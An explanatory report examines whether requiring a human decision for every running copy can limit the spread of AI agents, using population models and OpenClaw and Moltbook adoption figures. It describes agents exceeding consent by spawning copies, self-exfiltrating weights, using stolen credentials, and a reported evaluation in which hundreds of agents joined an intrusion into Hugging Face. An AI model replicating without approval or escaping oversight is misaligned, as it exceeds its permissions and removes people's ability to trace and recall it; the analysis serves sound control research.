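# Can requiring human adoption for every copy limit how far AI agents spread?

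## What copying, adoption and spread mean

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands, sending messages or filling in forms. Because agents are programs, anyone with the right files and a computer, or an account with a company that supplies both, can start another in minutes at little cost. Nothing in the technology itself limits how many there can be.

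One proposed limit on the spread of AI agents is a human adoption requirement, a rule or design under which a copy of an agent may run only after a person buys, installs, consents to or registers it. The person or organisation whose decision starts the copy is its adopter. The idea is attractive because people are limited in number and take time to decide, so agents should not be able to multiply faster than people approve them. How well the limit works depends on what counts as a copy, what counts as approval, and whether copies can be started without it.

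### What there is to copy

A model's weights are numbers that it learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. They play a large part in determining what the model produces from a given input. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters take up a terabyte. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the weights at 1.56 terabytes. That is between four and five bits per parameter, so Moonshot evidently stores them in a compact format. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them.

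The files that distinguish one agent from another can be tiny compared with a model's weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that drew a lot of interest in early 2026, keeps an agent's instructions, personality and memory in a handful of text files (the "agent files") totaling roughly 50 kilobytes. The rest is either public code or a model that runs on someone else's machines and is accessed over the internet. Kimi K3's weights are about thirty million times as large as the agent files. A slow home connection of 10 megabits a second would upload the agent files in a fraction of a second and the weights in about two weeks.

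Neither kind of file does anything until a computer runs it. In this report, a copy is one more running agent that can act on its own, so a stored file that nothing runs does not count. Counting weight files does not show how many copies there are, because one set of weights on a provider's servers can serve a great many agents at once. Counting machines does not work either, because a single conversation with a model may involve a shifting set of chips in data centres on several continents (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*).

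### Three ways to spread

An agent can spread when someone, or the agent itself, copies its weights to new hardware and runs the model there. Researchers call it self-exfiltration when a model moves its own weights out of its developer's control. A copy that has its own weights does not depend on a provider, but it needs a machine that can hold the whole model, which rules out nearly every privately owned computer for the largest models. The size of the weights also makes unauthorised transfer hard for today's models, and some developers have started to add safeguards against it. Much of this obstacle disappears for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

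Copying only the agent files is far easier. The new copy still calls a model hosted by a company, so it needs an account, someone to pay the bill, and the company's continued willingness to serve it. In a harmless case, a woman asks her agent to set up a second instance of itself on a server she rents. The two agents have the same personality and much the same aims, both run at her expense, and she is the adopter of both. If the second agent then starts a third that she never asked for, the third is an unadopted copy, meaning one that runs without any person having agreed to it, even though it may be technically identical to the second.

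An agent of this kind also depends less on its provider than it may seem to, because it can change models and keep its files. When Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison counted seven companies already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price, so an agent refused by one could have turned to the other six.

People can also spread agents, or at least their characters. Someone finds a prompt that gives a chatbot a particular persona, then pastes it into their own chat or posts it where others will see it. Because a person carries out every step, something like adoption happens without being required, though people don't always understand much of what is going on.

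Self-replication is narrower than spread. It means an agent sets up another working copy of itself without human help, whether it uses weights or agent files. Prompts that people share and agents that sell well spread with human help, so their spread is not self-replication.

### Counting a population

Limiting a population of agents requires a rule for counting them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of how such populations grow, gives the most explicit rule available. It counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a model. A system joins the population when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add members. Copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to the population only if it produces an additional active system that can help add more. A controller and its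 internal subagents (agents it launches to do parts of its task) count as one unit when they act as one system.

The rule has precedents in earlier research. Researchers who model botnets, which are networks of computers that someone has taken over and runs remotely, distinguish a machine that an intruder has merely broken into from one that has connected to the network's command structure. In tests of replication, evaluators have checked whether a newly established system can itself replicate.

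Three ordinary cases show how the rule works.

- **A backup file.** It adds nothing, because nothing is running. If the owner restores it after the original agent has stopped, the count still does not change: the agent has moved or restarted. If she restores it while the original is still running, and the restored agent can help start others, the count goes up by one.
- **A second chat window.** It usually adds nothing either. A chatbot that can only write replies has no means of helping to set up another system. If the second window opens an agent session with its own tools and budget, and that session can launch further agents, it counts. The model may be identical in both cases; what differs is what the session can do.
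- **A subagent.** While it works on a piece of the controller's task and reports back, it counts together with the controller. If it carries on by itself after the controller has stopped, it looks much more like a unit of its own.

This count leaves out some copies. For example, a customer-service agent may answer e-mails and issue refunds but have no way to launch anything. It is a copy because it acts on its own, and most people would want somebody to be answerable for it. But it is not a unit in Crawley and Tanaka's sense, because it cannot help add members. Their count suits questions about growth, but a count of all the agents in operation would also include copies like this one.

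The phrase "act as one system" also leaves a lot to judgement. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents were pursuing a single goal for a single company, which suggests that they were one unit. But Crawley and Tanaka compare this deployment with OpenAI's published tests of at most 16 agents on security-related tasks, to show the gap between the number of agents that companies deploy and the number they test. That comparison only makes sense if each agent counts separately. Arbel and colleagues face the same problem in law. They propose to tell agents apart by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concede that such bundles are very difficult to find in a swarm.

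Under the rule, a population can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running. Crawley and Tanaka give the example of a 2026 incident at OpenAI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a capability evaluation took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately started the agents in that evaluation. A requirement that applies only when a copy starts would not have prevented their recruitment, because recruitment changes what an adopted agent is doing without adding agents.

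### Purchase, consent and accounts

"Adoption" covers at least three different demands on a person, and they differ in how often the person meets them.

A buyer with a flat licence pays once and may then run the agent as often as the licence permits. With metered pricing, the buyer pays for as long as anything runs. In July 2026, access to Kimi K3 cost $3 for every million tokens (word fragments) that the model read and $15 for every million that it wrote. Metering does restrain copying, because the hundredth copy costs as much as the first. But the buyer doesn't have to make a new decision for each copy, since the charges go to the same card and are billed at the end of the month.

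Consent, or the click that installs a program, takes a moment's attention, typically once per device or once per request. It is the smallest demand and the hardest for an outsider to verify afterwards. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented scene set in 2030, in which a phone owner taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The owner has agreed only to faster internet, but the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, and agents built on other companies' models join in. Three months later two FBI agents come to the door because the household's network has been piggybacking on nearby access points, including a defence contractor's.

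To open an account, a person must give some information about who they are. This can range from an e-mail address to a know-your-customer check, in which the seller must verify a customer's identity before serving them, as banks already do. People do this once per provider, however many agents they then run, so it does little to limit the number of agents. But it leaves the best record and gives the provider an account to close.

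A legislator could require any of these separately for each copy, and a developer could do so without a law. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, notes that a developer can settle such rules before releasing a model: who may copy it, what passes from one copy to the next, and how much computing power or other resources a new copy may obtain. But existing practice mostly works per account or per device. We can measure the difference by copies per adopter, the average number of running copies that one adoption decision allows. This number is one under a strict rule of one decision per copy, and at least seventeen in the scene with the phone.

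### The argument in five premises

The case for an adoption requirement as a limit on spread needs all of the following.

1. Every copy traces to a human decision.
2. Such decisions are limited in number.
3. Each decision allows few copies.
4. The decision is real and informed.
5. No important route to a running copy avoids the decision.

If all five hold, humans set the size of the agent population, and they do it knowingly.

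Premise 1 has decent support as a description of the present. Lo and Zhao write that AI systems replicate through deployment, and that humans currently keep considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated. They begin with Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. But influencing which systems spread is less control than deciding on every copy, and Lo and Zhao warn that machines' dependence on people may weaken or disappear as AI systems learn to maintain and replicate themselves with less help.

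The words "traces to" can also be read in two ways. On the loose reading, every copy has a human decision somewhere in its history, which is nearly always true but of little use. Among the threats Cadotte considers is a person who deliberately releases self-replicating agents outside any authorised system. Every descendant of those agents would trace to a human decision in the loose sense, because someone decided to release them. On the strict reading, somebody decided about this particular copy, or at least about a batch that included it. Only the strict reading sets any limit, and it is harder to establish.

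Premise 2 is true but sets only a loose limit by itself, because there are some eight billion people and one person can tap "Yes" many times in a day. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which depends in turn on how one counts. A defender could say that the phone owner's tap started a single unit, because the seventeen copies were acting as one system with the agent that launched them. That seems a fair answer if the worry is growth that feeds on itself, since a swarm that finishes its task and shuts down leaves no copies that could go on to spread. It is a much worse answer if the worry is how much can be done in a person's name after one tap. Seventeen is also a plausible number, since Arbel and colleagues quote Moonshot's claim that an earlier Kimi model could direct up to 100 subagents.

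Premise 4 requires decisions to be both real and informed, and these conditions can fail separately. A decision is not real if no person made it, for example because a program opened the account under a false name. It is not informed if the person agreed to something else or didn't know what they were agreeing to. Uninformed agreement still counts towards a numerical limit because a person had to give it, but it doesn't support the claim that people are choosing which agents spread.

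Premise 5 is different in kind from the three before it. If there are more decisions than expected, or each one allows more copies, the limit loosens roughly in proportion. But if unadopted copies can start further unadopted copies, their number isn't proportional to the number of adopters, so even a few could become many. Crawley and Tanaka are concerned that agents could use stolen credentials to run more agents, run open-weight models on computers they have broken into, or move their own weights to outside servers. None of these requires anyone's consent. Evidence is needed to determine whether any of them is an important route today, and the answer could change from year to year.

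### What "limit" could mean

People who say that adoption would limit the spread of agents may have any of three things in mind.

The most ambitious limit is a ceiling, which means the number of copies cannot rise above a figure that depends on how many people adopt and how much each of them runs. A ceiling needs premises 2, 3 and 5 to hold quite strictly. A single unbounded licence, or a single self-sustaining route that avoids adoption, would remove the ceiling.

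Slower growth is a more modest aim, and easier to achieve with an imperfect requirement. Even if people keep adopting agents, each decision takes time, which gives people longer to notice that something is wrong. If some agents evade the requirement, it can still slow all the others. The value of this delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

The third meaning is the ability to trace copies to their adopters and recall them. The number of copies matters little here, because one owner with a million registered agents is easier to deal with than a thousand agents whose owners nobody can find. Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's actions to a human "thin" identity, and distinguish it from "thick" identity, which means telling the agents themselves apart and is harder. Their own proposal would make agents traceable without capping their number. The law would create "A-corps", companies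 that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. The owner gives a digital certificate to a managing agent, which can pass limited permissions on to as many subordinate agents as it sees fit, and every authorised action can be traced back to the owner.

Recalling an agent is harder than tracing it, and the difficulty depends on how the agent spread. A provider can stop answering an agent that copied only its files, but it can't stop a copy that runs on its own weights this way. It can also be unclear what to recall, because a person who makes a copy may take the weights alone, the weights with the agent's instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and an agent can later rewrite its files or change its model. Crawley and Tanaka's rule gives the number of active systems, but not which of them are still the agent that somebody adopted.

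Tracing can fail even with a good register. Arbel and colleagues expect the people who make and use agents to prefer that the agents can't be traced to them, and they reckon that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. An adopter whom investigators identify may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. In Arbel and colleagues' story, the agents that probed the routers had shut down months before the FBI called, and nobody claimed the agent that had approved the connection.

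## How a limit on adoption affects population growth

If every running copy has an adopter, the number of copies is the number of adopters times the average number of copies each has. The number of adopters can't exceed the number of people, but copies per adopter has no natural limit. It depends on prices, licence terms and how much work people can find for agents. If a million adopters went from ten copies each to eighty, the total would rise from ten million to eighty million without any new adopters.

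### How adoption slows and stops

The standard description of how people run out comes from marketing. Frank Bass published it in 1969 to forecast first purchases of durable consumer goods, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that followed. The basic model is one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and dF/dt is how fast that fraction is rising. The coefficient p ("innovation") is the rate at which people adopt without influence from earlier adopters. The coefficient q ("imitation") measures that influence, so the term qF grows as the product spreads. The last factor, 1 − F, is the fraction still to adopt. Multiplying F by m, the total number of people who will ever adopt, which forecasters call the market potential, gives the number of adopters so far.

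At launch, F is close to zero and the adoption rate is about p. Imitation then speeds up adoption, but each new adopter also leaves one fewer person to adopt. Eventually the shrinking 1 − F outweighs the growing qF, and the adoption rate falls toward zero as F approaches 1. F therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

For past products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With those values, about 4% of the eventual adopters have adopted after one year, 33% after five, 81% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Adoption is fastest a little after six years, at a rate of 11% of the eventual total per year. AI agents may well spread faster, but the number of adopters would still level off at m.

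An adoption requirement that only slows people's decisions delays the spread of agents without lowering its ceiling. Suppose the paperwork makes everyone slower to decide and halves both p and q. Every point on the curve then takes exactly twice as long to reach, with the peak after a bit more than twelve years, but the curve still ends at m. The requirement lowers the ceiling only if it makes some people decide against agents altogether.

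The basic model also assumes that m is fixed, that each person adopts once, and that nobody stops. Langrené and colleagues describe extensions that relax each of these assumptions, including one that adds a term for adopters who stop. If a tenth of current adopters stopped each year, the curve with the values above would level off at about 76% of m. But when someone loses interest in their agents, the population shrinks only if those copies also shut down, and a forgotten agent on a rented server can keep running as long as the card payments go through.

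Other extensions cover repeat purchases and successive generations of a product. These matter because the basic model counts a person once, even if that person approves a new agent every morning. Under a rule of one decision per copy, the Bass curve gives the number of people taking part, so estimating the number of copies would also require measuring how many approvals each person grants.

The hardest quantity to estimate is m, the ceiling on the number of adopters. According to *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), forecasters estimate it before a launch from managers' opinions, figures from similar products, or Bayesian methods, which start from an assumed range of values and revise it as data come in. Early sales data can still give poor forecasts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) tested a Bass model on quarters left out of the fit, and its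 forecasts missed by 47% on average. The best model in the comparison, which represented how individual households choose, missed by 16%. The paper's explanation is that solar adoption was still at an early stage and had not yet traced out the S-shape. Agents are also at an early stage, so an estimate of m from current user numbers deserves the same distrust, and even if there is a ceiling, we may not know roughly where it is.

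### Copies without an adopter

So far every copy has had an adopter. Now suppose some copies run without one, and let U be their number. Both adopted and unadopted copies can produce new unadopted copies.

The first source depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that each existing copy gives rise to before it stops. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. The second source is a leak, e, the average number of unadopted copies that each adopted copy produces per generation, where a generation is the time one round of copying takes. Then

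next U = R × U + e × (adopted copies)

In an illustration with invented numbers, 1 million adopters have 10 copies each and e is 0.0001, so the 10 million adopted copies leak 1,000 unadopted ones per generation. If R is 0.8 and U starts at zero, U rises to 5,000 and stays there, because 5,000 copies leave 4,000 successors and the leak adds another 1,000. Each leaked copy and its descendants total 5 copies on average over all generations (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). Dawson (2017), in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*, gives the general result that with a steady inflow and R below 1, the average population settles at the inflow divided by 1 − R.

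If R is 1.1 instead, and nothing else changes, there is no level at which U settles.

| Generation | Unadopted copies, R = 0.8 | Unadopted copies, R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4,463 | 15,937 |
| 20 | 4,942 | 57,275 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.16 million |
| 100 | 5,000 | 138 million |

When R is 0.8, the adoption requirement limits even the number of copies that evade it. Halving the number of adopters would halve U from 5,000 to 2,500. If the leak stopped, fewer than 60 of those 5,000 copies would remain after 20 generations.

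When R is 1.1, the requirement does very little to limit growth. Even if all leaks stopped after generation 20, the population of 57,000 unadopted copies would keep growing by 10% a generation, because the requirement applies only to adopted copies and R describes the unadopted ones. Making the leak ten times smaller from the start would only delay this growth by about 24 generations. Whether that delay is useful depends on how long a generation lasts, which could be months or, as with the fastest computer worms, seconds.

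(No real population grows forever, of course. Dawson's lectures include the logistic equation, in which growth slows as a population approaches the number its environment can support. For unadopted copies that number would depend on the computers within their reach, and people's consent would have nothing to do with it.)

The population can still grow large when R is just below 1. In the example, it settles at 10,000 copies when R is 0.9 and at 100,000 when R is 0.99. When R is exactly 1, U keeps growing by 1,000 every generation. A small error in measuring R can therefore matter more than a large error in counting adopters.

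These are averages, and chance matters a good deal when numbers are small. Dawson shows that a line of descent from a single copy is certain to die out if R is below 1, and may still die out if R is above 1. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, simulated such lines and counted how many reached 100,000 agents. At an average of 1.1 successors, only 21% to 33% did, depending on how many successors each agent tried to start. A single leaked copy would therefore probably not take off. But ten separate leaks would give at least a 90% chance that one of them did, and the example has a thousand leaks per generation. A strict adoption rule could still help with R slightly above 1 if it kept the total number of leaks to one or two. At an average of 3 successors, at least 97% of Takashita's lines took off, so even a single leak would probably be enough.

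The same threshold applies when somebody has to approve each new copy. If every agent requests eight copies and the approver grants one request in seven, each agent has about 1.14 successors on average, so the population can grow even though the approver refuses most requests. Takashita concludes that the approval rate matters more than any single refusal, and that a cap on the total number of activations works even above the threshold. The calculation assumes that the approval rate stays the same however many requests arrive. That seems realistic for an automatic policy but less so for a person, who has limited time to respond. If an adopter gets tired of responding and selects "always allow", approval becomes automatic.

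Using the equation for U requires measuring R, e and the length of a generation, and checking that R and e hold steady as the population grows. A good register of adopted copies gives their number, but it doesn't give R or U because it leaves out unadopted copies.

### When the adopted population keeps expanding

In the worked example, the adopted population stays at 10 million. Cadotte proves what happens if an authorised population keeps growing instead, using what ecologists call a source–sink model, in which one population supplies members to another that would decline on its own.

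Let the authorised population start at A and multiply by a factor g each generation, with g above 1, while R for the unauthorised copies stays below 1. Starting from none, the expected number of unauthorised copies after t generations is

U = e × A × (g^t − R^t) / (g − R)

Because R is below 1, R^t approaches zero, and U eventually grows by a factor of g each generation, the same as its source. Every unauthorised line still dies out, but the total grows because new lines start faster than old ones disappear.

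Suppose the 10 million adopted copies in the example grow by 5% a generation, with the same leak and with R at 0.8. After 100 generations there are 1.3 billion adopted copies and about 526,000 unadopted ones, compared with 5,000 unadopted copies if the adopted population had stayed level. An inspector who followed a sample of unadopted lines would miss this growth, because each line would die out. Tracking the ratio of unadopted to adopted copies would not reveal it either, because the ratio is 0.04%, slightly less than the 0.05% in the level case.

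Cadotte's result holds only if g stays above 1, so an adoption requirement could limit this kind of growth, but only if it also limits how many copies each adopter may run. With that limit, once no new adopters remain, the adopted population stops growing and the unadopted one levels off with it. Without it, the adopted population can keep growing for years after the Bass curve flattens.

Cadotte also covers inflows that vary over time in any way, whatever their source. With such inflows, a limit on how many unadopted copies exist at one time does not necessarily limit their total running time, measured as one unit per copy per generation. Each arrival adds 1/(1 − R) units on average, or 5 in the example, so the total over all time is finite only if the total inflow is finite. The total inflow can be infinite even when the inflow shrinks toward zero. If 1,000 copies leak in the first generation,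 then 500, 333, 250 and so on, the number in existence tends to zero but total running time grows without limit. If each copy does a little damage for as long as it runs, total running time is the quantity to limit, and a steady population of 5,000 adds 5,000 units to it every generation.

These results concern expected numbers, which are a weak kind of cap. An expected number of 5,000 unadopted copies, by itself, still allows up to a one in ten chance of finding 50,000 or more. Cadotte's simulations check the mathematics against invented populations. Applying it to a real deployment would require measuring how fast the authorised population grows, how often it produces unauthorised copies, and how quickly monitoring removes them. Cadotte proposes experiments that vary these separately, because a team that only gets better at removing unauthorised copies may not notice that more are being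 produced.

An agent's R can also depend on which other agents it meets. In another of Cadotte's simulations, two lineages started with 256 agents each. Each agent left 0.75 offspring on average, and could leave one more if it met a member of the other lineage. On its own, each lineage shrank to about 3% of its starting size within 12 generations, but when the two were put together, each grew to nearly 20 times its starting size. Both grew in all 32 runs. When Cadotte kept the lineages together but removed the bonus for meeting, both shrank. An evaluator who measured R for each lineage separately would have found it below 1 and judged both harmless.

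### When success depends on numbers

Crawley and Tanaka build their model around this possibility, but they start with agents that act independently. Their growth equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κs − μ)

N is the number of active units, counted by the rule described earlier, and τ is the average duration of an attempt to add more. Each attempt succeeds with probability s. Crawley and Tanaka call this probability q, but q already stands for imitation here. A successful attempt adds κ units on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its units during each interval of length τ.

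The population grows if κs is larger than μ, so the success rate s must exceed μ/κ, the loss rate divided by the additions per success. If a population loses a fifth of its members per interval and each success adds one, more than one attempt in five has to succeed. The population's size doesn't change this threshold, because ten times as many units bring ten times the additions and ten times the losses. The condition is the same as R above 1, because a unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κs units in each, so R equals κs/μ. The number of adopters doesn't affect the threshold either, but shutting down unadopted copies sooner raises μ and therefore the success rate needed for growth.

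In Crawley and Tanaka's model of cooperation, all N units work on one shared attempt, and its chance of failure falls by a constant proportion each time the group doubles. A small group may succeed too rarely to replace its losses, while a larger group of identical agents succeeds often enough. In that case, the population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

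In their illustration, the largest group tested has 16 agents and succeeds 10% of the time, while growth requires a 20% success rate. Each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 2.4% of its previous value. A bit under five doublings bring it from 90% down to 80%, so the critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would correctly report that they can't sustain themselves, but would learn little about whether 500 could.

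The benefit of cooperation enters through an exponent, β, which is 0.035 in the illustration:

critical size = 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/β)

Because β is in the exponent, the critical size is extremely sensitive to it. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, neither of which involved adding agents to a population, and got values from 0.025 to 0.328. With everything else in the formula unchanged, these values give critical sizes from about 1,780 down to 23. Each fit rests on three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that their curve doesn't contradict what is known. They also cite evidence that the overhead of coordination can outweigh its benefits.

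Whether a group grows also depends on how it coordinates. If extra agents partly duplicate one another's work, the critical size in the illustration rises to about 1,714. If a shared bottleneck limits the whole group's useful work, the critical size is about 550, but no group would grow if the benefit from cooperation were slightly smaller. If agents in large groups interfere with one another's work, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, and larger ones shrink back.

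Every version of the model assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, that a group loses the same fraction of its members whatever its size, and that the resources for new units never become scarce. Each also assumes that a successful joint attempt adds units in proportion to the group's size. The assumption about losses seems the most doubtful, since a large population is probably easier to notice, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting losses vary with size as a natural extension. They call the model a toy theory and say that it doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

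Even so, it shows a weakness in the worked example, where the 5,000 unadopted copies stay at 5,000 only if R remains 0.8 at that size. If they could all cooperate, and behaved like the agents in Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, R would be 0.5 for a group of 16, 1 for a group of 463, and about 1.3 for a group of 5,000. The leak could then push the population past the threshold of 463, and stopping the leak afterwards would not bring the population back down. An adoption requirement that keeps the leak small enough could therefore prevent growth that it could not reverse.

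The threshold also affects what the requirement should count. One account can run many agents, so the requirement would have to limit copies per adopter to make a group of 463 harder to assemble. Even then, agents from several adopters could work together.

To use the model, researchers would need to know the success rate at several group sizes, the number of units that each success adds, and the rate at which units disappear. Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories collect these figures by gradually enlarging groups in controlled environments, which they call population pacing. Laboratories would have to repeat the measurements for each new AI model, because more capable agents can pass the threshold in smaller groups.

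## How fast people adopt agents and how many copies each runs

People already run many agents, which gives some evidence on two of the five premises: that human decisions are limited in number, and that each decision allows few copies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, is a well-documented case of fast adoption. Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, shows how hard it is to count the agents each person runs.

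### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. A user installs it on a laptop or a rented server, connects it to a company's model, and gives it instructions through a messaging app. Few people installed it at first. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that scans by the security company Bitsight had found almost 1,000 instances (running installations) exposed to the internet by 27 January 2026.

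Censys, another company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). Google searches for the program's original name, Clawdbot, peaked on 27 January, and Bitsight's count rose by 177% from that day to the next. Many people probably started running the agent within a day or two of hearing about it.

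By March the craze had reached the general public in China. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 1,000 people lining up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers installed OpenClaw on the laptops of students, retirees and office workers.

The most widely quoted measure of adoption is stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars after about two months, and Cruz found that the three most-starred projects on the site took far longer to reach that number. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) puts the total above 360,000 in May, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 on 26 August.

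With average values for past products, the Bass model predicts that adoption will peak after six years. OpenClaw's weekly downloads peaked after four months, even though someone had to decide on each installation and do some fairly awkward technical work. Requiring a human decision evidently does little to slow adoption when millions of people can decide at the same time.

### What the counts measure

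None of these figures is a count of running agents. People can star a program with one click, often without ever installing it, and few remove the star later. The total therefore kept rising through the summer while interest collapsed. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a Chinese report on the decline, gives an average of 5,900 new stars a day in February and March and about 800 a week in late August, a 98% drop in the daily rate. GitHub also lists 81,000 forks, which are copies of the source code that may not be running anywhere.

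Download counts overstate the number of users because they include updates. According to Huxiu, weekly downloads of OpenClaw from npm, a registry for software packages, passed 1.5 million in mid-March. OpenClaw's developers released 106 stable versions in 230 days, or more than three a week. If every installation downloaded every update, 1.5 million weekly downloads would come from fewer than half a million installations.

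The release schedule also makes the later fall in downloads harder to interpret. By the end of August, downloads were back to their level before the boom. Huxiu treats this as a sign that users were leaving, and many surely were, but the developers had also gone almost seven weeks without a stable release, so existing users had little new to download.

Counts of exposed instances are more informative, since the software is at least running. But scanners detect only installations that answer from the public internet. They miss agents on ordinary laptops, where OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the same machine, and agents whose owners use a protected connection. The total also depends on whether instances or internet addresses are counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663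 addresses. Cruz's total of more than 30,000 covers every instance Bitsight saw between 27 January and 8 February, including those online for only part of that time.

The best later figure is probably Censys' count of 63,070 exposed instances on 31 March, which longform.social quotes, because it comes from the same company as the January count. The number had roughly tripled in two months, after growing about twentyfold in a week. However, *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed instances in late March. That is about eight times Censys' figure for around the same date, so no single estimate of how many people adopted OpenClaw is very reliable.

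An exposed instance may also be idle, because a server keeps answering scanners after its owner stops using it. Counting active agents requires evidence of activity, and the public data on OpenClaw contain little. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studies ClawHub, the public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw. As with stars, the total number of listings kept rising after activity had faded. It grew from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, although the creation of new listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that by May. The paper treats the registry's download figures as a measure of attention rather than use.

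Even the number of changes proposed to OpenClaw's own code is a poor measure of human interest. Xiong and Zhang counted 16,859 in March, but maintainers told GitHub that some contributors ran automated systems that submitted hundreds at once.

### Why adoption slowed

Early versions of OpenClaw required a key for a paid model service and typed commands, which most people don't know how to provide. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributes the end of the craze there largely to this difficulty and to the cost of tokens. That cost rose when Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, and Huxiu reports that it doubled for users who switched to metered access. A company's pricing policy therefore helped limit OpenClaw's spread, as people expect an adoption requirement to do.

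Some people adopted OpenClaw and then gave up on it. By early April, according to a Taipei Times column (2026), people who had charged to install it had switched to charging to remove it or to recover files it had accidentally deleted. The column attributes much of the earlier rush to install it to fear of missing out.

Others moved to competing products. In late August, a rival called Hermes Agent was gaining nearly 9,000 stars a week, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. Switching products leaves the total number of agents about the same, so OpenClaw's decline is weaker evidence of a general ceiling on agents than it may seem.

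Official restrictions are harder to assess. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report from March, describes notices warning state-owned enterprises and government agencies against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees faced an outright ban, which sometimes covered personal phones on the employer's network. Other notices required prior approval, a small-scale adoption requirement where the employer decides instead of the user. But several local governments were subsidizing companies that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent, Alibaba and others were promoting versions that took one click to adopt.

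Capelouto notes that the United States now has more OpenClaw instances than China. That doesn't show the restrictions worked, because Censys had already found more in the United States in January, before the notices went out.

Security warnings seem to have had a limited effect in the early months. Steinberger wrote that "most non-techies should not install this", and the setup screen also showed prominent warnings, but the number of exposed instances still tripled between January and the end of March.

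This evidence supports the premise that human decisions are limited in number reasonably well. New adoption of OpenClaw slowed sharply within a year, long before everyone had tried it. But it seems to have slowed because the agent was expensive and difficult to use, and developers are working on both problems. Version 2.0, released on 31 August, is much simpler to install and accepts existing ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. If effort was holding people back, they will adopt future agents more readily.

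Hotmail, a free e-mail service launched in 1996, added a line to users' outgoing messages inviting recipients to open an account, and it signed up about 12 million users in a year and a half. A mailbox sent messages only when someone wrote them, so mailboxes in active use could not greatly outnumber the people using them. OpenClaw agents, by contrast, can keep working while their owners sleep, and the software doesn't limit each person to one agent.

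### How many agents each person has

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

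The most quoted figure for copies per adopter, an average of 88, is a bad one, partly because one person registered many of the accounts behind it. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that the security researcher Gal Nagli, who investigated the site for Wiz, had registered 500,000 accounts using one agent. A few days later, Fortune (2026) put his total at 1 million, when the site claimed 1.6 million. Without his accounts, the average falls to between 35 and 59.

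The database may also be missing some owners. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), linking an agent to a human operator was optional. Dividing the number of registered agents by the number of recorded owners could therefore attribute other people's agents to those owners.

The largest problem is that a registration is just a row in a database. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register accounts and no means of checking that an "agent" was an AI. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and comments from its launch to 6 October. Only 184,909 agents had ever posted or commented, about 12% of those registered. The choice of count changes the average enormously:

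| Agents counted | Number | Per owner, with 17,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| All registrations (Wiz) | 1.5 million | 88 |
| The same, without Nagli's first 500,000 | 1 million | 59 |
| Registrations in early February, without Nagli's 1 million | 600,000 | 35 |
| Agents that posted or commented within eight months (De Marzo and colleagues) | 184,909 | 11 |
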